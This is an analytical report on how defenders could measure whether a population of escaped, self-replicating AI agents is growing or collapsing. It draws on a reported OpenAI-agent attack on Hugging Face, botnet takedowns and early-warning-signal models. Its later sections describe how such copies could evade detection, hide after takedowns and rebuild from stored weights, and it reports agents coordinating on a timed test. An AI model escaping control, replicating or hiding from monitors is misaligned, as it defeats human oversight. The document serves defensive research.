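*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of the attack, which combined the company's own logs with logs from an outside computing environment that the attackers had used. The reconstruction recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. If 700 agents were responsible, that is about 25 recovered actions and nine clusters per agent. Counting each cluster as a separate attacker would then overstate the number of agents about ninefold, while treating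 the whole campaign as the work of a single program would understate it by a factor of 700.

Changes in activity would have been just as hard to interpret. More events per hour could mean more agents, or the same agents working faster. When the activity stopped, the agents might have shut down, lost access or moved to another target. Many of the runs ended early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July.

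Even in the inside records, the rise in the number of agents posting does not show that agents were multiplying. On the main board, 53 agents had posted within three hours of the first message and 76 within six, as existing agents found the board. Participation jumped again on 10 and 11 July, after OpenAI launched new batches. A growth rate fitted to these numbers would reflect arrivals, like a count of disease cases brought in by travellers, and would not show whether the agents could reproduce.

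The inside count also came too late to guide a response. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the attack had ended. Its monitoring had raised alerts about earlier agent activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the leaders of its response teams did not yet understand why the message board mattered. The outside investigators received the nearly complete transcripts on 15 August and published their count on 26 August, after spending six days on site and using about $400,000 in computing credits.

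With that data, they could reconstruct when each agent had been active, usually to within a minute or so where the transcripts contained enough known times. This made accurate hourly counts possible, but only in retrospect and with the operator's help. A rogue population has no authorised operator to hand over transcripts. Defenders might recover some from seized machines, but they would normally start with the kind of evidence Hugging Face had.

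### Botnets under removal

Botnets are networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Among the software populations that defenders have counted while trying to remove them, botnets are the closest to a rogue AI population. Most botnets spread with human help and depend on human operators, so they are only a partial guide to AI systems that would make their own decisions.

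Researchers often count infected machines with a sinkhole. Infected machines regularly contact certain internet addresses for instructions. If defenders take over those addresses, the machines contact the defenders' servers instead, and each contact shows that an infection is still active.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used sinkhole records to follow Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of Windows computers. Defenders had disabled the botnet as a criminal tool by taking over its control addresses, but six years later, long after its creators had abandoned it, nearly a million machines were still infected. The researchers compared countries and found no visible effect from national clean-up centres. Infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, the old operating system on many of the infected machines.

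The main difficulty was that a sinkhole records internet addresses, not machines. Many internet providers give a home computer a new address from time to time, so a count over a long period includes the same machine repeatedly. An office may also put 50 infected computers behind one address, so they appear as one. Asghari and colleagues reduced the first error by counting addresses hour by hour, since few machines change address within an hour. An hourly count misses machines that are switched off at the time.

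*Your Botnet Is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross et al., 2009) shows how large the first error can be. The researchers took control of a botnet called Torpig for ten days and used identifiers sent by its infected machines to tell them apart. They counted about 183,000 machines but 1.25 million IP addresses, nearly seven times as many. If internet providers had started to change addresses less often, the address count could have fallen sharply without any machines being cleaned.

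The Emotet botnet shows how a population can return after its count has dropped almost to zero. According to the US Department of Justice, Emotet infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021. Police in several countries then seized its servers, and in April 2021 they used the botnet's own update system to remove the software from infected machines. Emotet reappeared in November 2021, when operators installed it on computers already infected with the TrickBot malware. By March 2022, the security company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines. The two totals cover different periods and come from different methods, so their ratio does not reliably measure how far Emotet had recovered.

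A defender who monitored only Emotet infections during the summer of 2021 would have seen a nearly extinct population, but its operators could still rebuild it using a different botnet. A rogue AI population could similarly be rebuilt from stored weights.

A more recent study, *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025), examined police action against websites that sell attacks meant to overload other sites with traffic. More than half the sites seized in the first wave, in December 2022, returned, typically within a day, so a count of websites would have suggested that the action had largely failed. But the returning sites had lost 80% to 90% of their visitors, which would have suggested that it had nearly succeeded. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, and the overall effect on attacks lasted about six weeks at most.

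### Who holds the records

Defenders looking for a rogue AI population could draw on several kinds of record, but no single organisation would hold them all. The table lists the main ones and how each could mislead.

| What defenders could count | Who holds the record | Why the count could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Infected machines | Their owners, security companies, sinkhole operators | One machine may have many addresses, and many machines may share one |
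| Computing accounts and rented servers | Cloud and hosting companies | One account may run many copies, and a false name may hide who uses it |
| Network traffic | Internet providers and network operators | Encryption hides the content, and lawful AI services may produce similar traffic |
| Payments | Banks, payment companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | One payment may support many copies, and stolen computing power needs none |
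| Attacks and break-ins | The organisations attacked | Activity may change while the number of copies stays the same |
| Agent transcripts | Whoever runs the computers, if anyone kept them | They may be missing, incomplete or altered |

Cloud companies would probably have the most useful records of rented machines, because they know when each server starts and stops and can inspect suspicious accounts. They would have no records of copies running on hijacked home or office computers. Payment records could show whether the population was earning enough to keep renting servers, which affects its growth margin, but a population with savings could keep growing for a while after its income stopped.

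Combining two incomplete lists can give a better estimate of a population's size than either list alone. Ecologists do this when they mark some animals, release them and see how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose a group of cloud companies identifies 400 servers that run rogue copies, and network operators independently identify 300, with 60 servers on both lists. The network operators found 60 of the 400, or 15%. If they found the same share of the whole population, the population is about 300/0.15 = 2,000 servers, although the two lists together name only 640.

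The estimate depends on the two lists being independent. If careless copies are more likely to appear on both, the overlap will be too large. With 120 servers in common instead of 60, the estimate would drop to 1,000. The estimate would also leave out copies that neither group could ever detect, such as weights on a disconnected disk. Both groups would have to agree on whether to count servers, copies of the weights or agents, and share their lists quickly enough to repeat the estimate before the population changed.

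## Would the signals show whether a rogue AI population is collapsing or recovering?

Early warning signals alone would probably not show whether a rogue AI population is collapsing or recovering. Some of the conditions the signals need might hold for a while, but defenders would see only part of the population, and the copies could change or hide before defenders had a useful record. Direct measurements of growth look more promising. There is no known rogue population to test this on, so the arguments on both sides are inferences from models, biology and other software.

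No published work appears to propose or criticise judging a rogue AI population by its variance or autocorrelation. The nearest precedent, *Human Values Matter* (2026), used autocorrelation to judge how close each of several simulated communities of AI agents was to a tipping point. It found values of 0.985 under one condition and 0.958 under another, which in the linear model correspond to recovery times of about 66 and 23 time steps. But the researchers could count every agent, and a steady trend in numbers can also produce values this high.

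Other proposals aim to detect whether an AI system has escaped control, rather than whether an escaped population is growing. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, applies a method called indications and warning. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 traces that an escaped system might leave in public or partly public records. They note that nobody has validated their framework on a real incident.

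### A stable size to return to

The signals depend on how quickly a population returns to its stable size, so they work only if it has one. A rogue population could have one if it ran short of computers to use. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between AI agents, includes a model of this kind. The infected share of agents settles at one minus the ratio of the clean-up rate to the spread rate. When operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the attack spreads 21 to 32 times as fast as they remove it, so 95% to 97% of agents stay infected. If they cleaned half of them per cycle, the formula would give 52% to 69%. This is logistic growth with proportional removal, so the population should return to its stable size more slowly as clean-up increases, and the usual signals should appear.

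That model has a fixed number of agents to infect, whereas a rogue population might keep finding new computers. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, modelled agents that work together to add more agents, with no limit on resources. A joint attempt by N agents succeeds with probability p(N), which rises with N. Success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and the population loses a fraction μ of its agents during each attempt. On average,

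change in N per attempt = N(κ·p(N) − μ)

The population grows if its success rate, p(N), is above μ/κ and shrinks if it is below. In one of their examples, a population of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs a 20% success rate to hold steady, and each doubling of its size cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%. A population below about 463 agents then dies out, and a larger one grows without limit. Neither settles at a stable size, so the formulas for the signals don't apply.

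An observer might still mistake a population near the threshold for a stable one. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, a population of 400 agents shrinks by only about 0.2% per attempt, and one of 600 grows by about 0.4%.

The threshold in this model is an Allee effect, and a need for shared income could create one too. Suppose each copy earns $10 a day more than its own computer costs, but the population also needs $1,000 a day for services that all the copies share. With fewer than 100 copies, the population runs at a loss. Copies that run on hijacked machines and need no shared services would not have this weakness, and a single survivor could start again. Little evidence shows which case is more realistic. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents.

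A fold requires a stable size as well as an unstable one. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting the loss rate rise with population size, since defenders may find large populations more easily. This could stop growth at some upper size, and increasing pressure could then bring the stable and unstable sizes together. The signals would be most useful near that point, as with other folds.

### Small, independent shocks

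Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen describe two further conditions. Shocks must fade much faster than the population recovers, and the population must recover much faster than the pressure changes.

Some losses would fit the first condition because they would mostly happen at different times, as when copies lose access to accounts, run out of money or stop because someone restarts a computer. But copies of the same model also share weaknesses and may depend on the same companies. Suppose an average of 50 out of 1,000 copies are lost each day. If each copy has an independent 5% chance of removal, the daily loss has a standard deviation of about 7. If all the losses instead come from one hosting company, which runs 500 of the copies and has a 10% chance each day of finding and closing them all, the standard deviation is 150. The variance would then mostly reflect how often the company acted, and would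 be a poor measure of how quickly the population recovers.

### Pressure that changes slowly

Defenders might increase the pressure gradually, as companies improve their checks and owners update their computers. By the earlier estimate, a population whose return rate falls steadily from 0.5 per day to zero over 200 days has time for about 100 recoveries at the start, but for only four once the rate has fallen to 0.1 per day.

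A coordinated takedown is too abrupt to produce early warning signals. If the pressure stays constant until the day when police and hosting companies remove 80% of the copies, the population does not approach a threshold gradually, so there is no reason for its recovery from small disturbances to slow beforehand. The takedown may not move the population closer to a tipping point. If the surviving copies can spread as easily as before, and growth is logistic with a growth margin of 0.1 per day, the population will grow from 20% of its stable size to 90% in about 36 days. To make the collapse last, defenders would have to lower the growth margin, for example by fixing the flaw that let copies onto new machines.

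Switching between controls can be worse than keeping either one. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, gives an example in which two sets of rules would each drive a population to extinction, but alternating between them doubles it every generation. This could happen if, under one set of rules, each copy on a rented server places two copies on home computers before defenders remove it, while copies on home computers leave none. Under the other set, the reverse is true. Under either set alone, the population dies out after two generations. If defenders switch every generation, the new copies are always where they can reproduce. Testing each set of rules separately would wrongly suggest that the population was bound to collapse.

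### Long records and comparison populations

Defenders could build a long record quickly by counting connections every hour. But hourly counts help less if the population takes weeks to recover. Defenders might also start counting only after a major attack, when the numbers are already changing fast.

Comparison populations would be harder to arrange. Defenders could hardly leave one rogue population alone while they attacked another, and copies might move between the two. Defenders could instead run contained copies in a laboratory, but these would not face the same owners, companies and police. A contained population could still show how the signals behave under known pressure, but not whether a hot summer or a network failure had affected the population outside.

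### Counting one copy in twenty

Partial counts would be a problem even if all these conditions held. Suppose a population has a mean size M, a variance V and an autocorrelation ρ, and each count includes every copy independently with detection probability p. Then

observed mean = pM

observed variance = p²V + p(1 − p)M

observed autocorrelation = ρ·p²V / observed variance

The term p(1 − p)M is the variance added by random sampling, because the observer counts only some of the copies. With 1,000 copies, a variance of 4,000, an autocorrelation of 0.9 and a detection probability of 5%, real fluctuations contribute 10 to the observed variance and this sampling contributes 47.5. The observed autocorrelation is therefore only about 0.16.

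The table compares this starting point with three possible changes. In the second row, the return rate is a fifth of its starting value, which raises the true variance fivefold and the true autocorrelation to 0.98.

| Situation | Detection probability | Observed mean | Observed variance | Observed autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 50 | 57.5 | 0.16 |
| Recovery five times slower | 5% | 50 | 97.5 | 0.50 |
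| Population unchanged, detection halves | 2.5% | 25 | 26.9 | 0.08 |
| Population unchanged, detection improves | 20% | 200 | 320 | 0.45 |

When recovery really slows, the observed variance increases by a factor of only 1.7 instead of five. The observed autocorrelation roughly triples, which is a clearer signal, but it rises almost as much when defenders simply get better at finding copies.

When the detection rate halves, the observed mean and variance both fall by about half, which looks as if efforts to eliminate the population are working. If autocorrelation also fell, the false decline would be more convincing, because in the arrivals model numbers and autocorrelation fall together as a population approaches elimination.

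Detection can change just because more people are looking. In September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers then kept finding more sites where agents had gathered. A count of known sites would have risen that week even if the agents had done nothing new.

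The decay time that O'Dea and Drake recommend avoids this confusion in principle. At the starting point, the observed autocorrelation is 0.157 between counts one step apart and 0.141 between counts two steps apart. Dividing the second by the first gives the true autocorrelation, 0.9, whatever the detection probability. But with 100 counts, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so the ratio would be almost meaningless. It would take about 160 counts just to tell an autocorrelation of 0.16 from zero.

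Brett, O'Dea and colleagues (2018) found in *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data* that early warning signals can still work when only some cases are counted. They simulated a disease that spread more and more easily over 20 years and compared it with one that did not spread between people. The trend in autocorrelation separated the two almost perfectly when every case was reported. With under 5% of cases reported, the emerging disease still showed the stronger trend about 83% of the time, and the mean and variance still worked extremely well.

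However, average reporting stayed constant throughout each of those simulations, and the comparison was easy. Brett and colleagues also found that the signals became much less reliable when reporting was very uneven, with long gaps and occasional bursts. Uneven detection would cause the same problem for rogue copies. If the detection probability varied randomly around 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, that variation alone would add about 100 to the observed variance. A fivefold rise in the true variance would then raise the observed variance by only about a quarter.

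The formulas also assume that each count is a fresh random sample. If the same careless copies are counted every day, the observed autocorrelation will be high even if the whole population recovers quickly.

### Adaptation and deliberate hiding

Rogue copies could adapt much faster than yeast, because one copy could in principle send an improvement to every other copy within a day. This is an inference about what software allows. If such an improvement restored a falling growth margin, five months of daily counts would mostly describe the population as it was before the improvement.

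Selection could also make copies harder to count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes the argument that copies better at evading detection would replace those that are easier to find. Suppose there are two variants with 500 copies each, and defenders detect 9% of one and 1% of the other. They would count about 50 copies. If removals then cut the more visible variant to 250 copies while the other grew to 750, they would count about 30, a 40% drop, even though there would still be 1,000 copies.

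No copy in this example needs to hide on purpose, but a capable AI system might recognise signs of monitoring and reduce its visible activity. When copies pass this behaviour on to new copies, it is adaptation, and the resulting distortion of the signals is masking. This differs from the biological cases, such as yeast, because the copies could respond to the measurement itself. Bollinger and colleagues give continuous activity at a non-human pace a low detection value for a related reason, since it is easy to mimic.

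Hiding would probably slow a population's growth, because a copy that stops working, earning and copying itself to avoid notice adds nothing to that growth. Defenders might therefore slow a population even when they cannot find it. But if the population keeps a few stored copies and waits for the search to end, a short period of lost growth may not matter much.

Silence after a takedown is weak evidence that the population is gone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a case in which some infrastructure remains disconnected after attempted containment. A surviving rogue AI would probably not reveal itself, and people would be tempted to restore the disconnected systems. Suppose defenders think there is a 50% chance that something survived. If a surviving population had an 80% chance of staying quiet for a month, a quiet month would lower the defenders' estimate only to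 44%. If it had a 10% chance of staying quiet, the estimate would fall to 9%.

### Measuring growth instead

The most useful alternatives would measure growth directly or check whether detection had changed. None is reliable alone.

| Measurement | What it could show | What could mislead defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of return after a partial takedown | Whether the survivors are growing | Survivors may be harder to detect |
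| Growth in a monitored sample | Whether each copy replaces itself | The sample may differ from the rest |
| Share of new variants | Which variant is gaining on the others | A rising share does not mean rising numbers |
| Independent counts | Whether numbers or detection have changed | Both counts may miss the same copies |

Defenders can also track how quickly the population returns after a takedown. If 200 copies remain and defenders detect 5% of them, they will count about 10. If the population grows 10% a day, they should count about 19 after a week and 38 after two weeks. Chance could easily explain the rise to 19, but probably not the rise to 38. The estimated growth rate does not depend on the detection probability as long as that probability stays constant, and unlike autocorrelation, it shows whether the population is growing or shrinking. If the population returns more slowly after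 each takedown, its growth margin is probably falling.

Signals can be hard to interpret after a takedown, because it removes the most visible copies first and may prompt the others to hide. Numbers could also rise because new copies keep escaping from elsewhere. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a replication test that could provide some laboratory evidence on recovery. In the test, an automated process periodically scales down the services an agent has deployed. Recording how quickly the services return after each cut would give the kind of measurement defenders need.

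Defenders could follow a sample of known copies and count how many successors each leaves before it disappears. If 50 copies leave 40 successors, the average is 0.8, but with ordinary chance variation the true average could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 1.05. With 200 copies and the same average, the range would narrow to about 0.68 to 0.92, which is good evidence that the sampled copies are not replacing themselves. Defenders would have to count successors that moved to other computers, or they would underestimate growth.

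The forum post *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* proposes offering products or services that a newly escaped agent would value, to get an early sign that such agents exist. These decoys could supply a sample of the population, but it would probably overrepresent careless copies. Cadotte also shows that two lineages can each shrink alone but grow exponentially when they help each other reproduce. A sample cut off from the rest of the population could therefore shrink while the population grew.

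**The share of new variants.** In the example where defenders detect 9% of one variant and 1% of the other, the hidden variant's true share rises from 50% to 75%, while its share of the detected copies rises from 10% to 25%. Defenders would badly underestimate how common it was but correctly see that it was gaining. Because the difference in detection stays constant, its numbers relative to the visible variant triple in both the population and the sample. This would warn defenders that a falling count might reflect adaptation.

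**Independent counts.** Comparing two separate lists can show a fall in detection that would be missed with only one. In the earlier example, lists of 400 and 300 servers with 60 in common gave an estimate of 2,000. If each group's detection probability then halves, they list 200 and 150, with 15 on both. Both lists are half as long, but the estimated population is still 200 × 150 / 15 = 2,000. With an overlap of 15, this estimate is uncertain by about a quarter either way, so the population has probably not halved.

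This requires independent lists, and also records that outsiders rarely have. Bollinger and colleagues judged that unexpected connections or replication across computer networks would be highly informative, but rated the feasibility of observing them without regulatory access as low.
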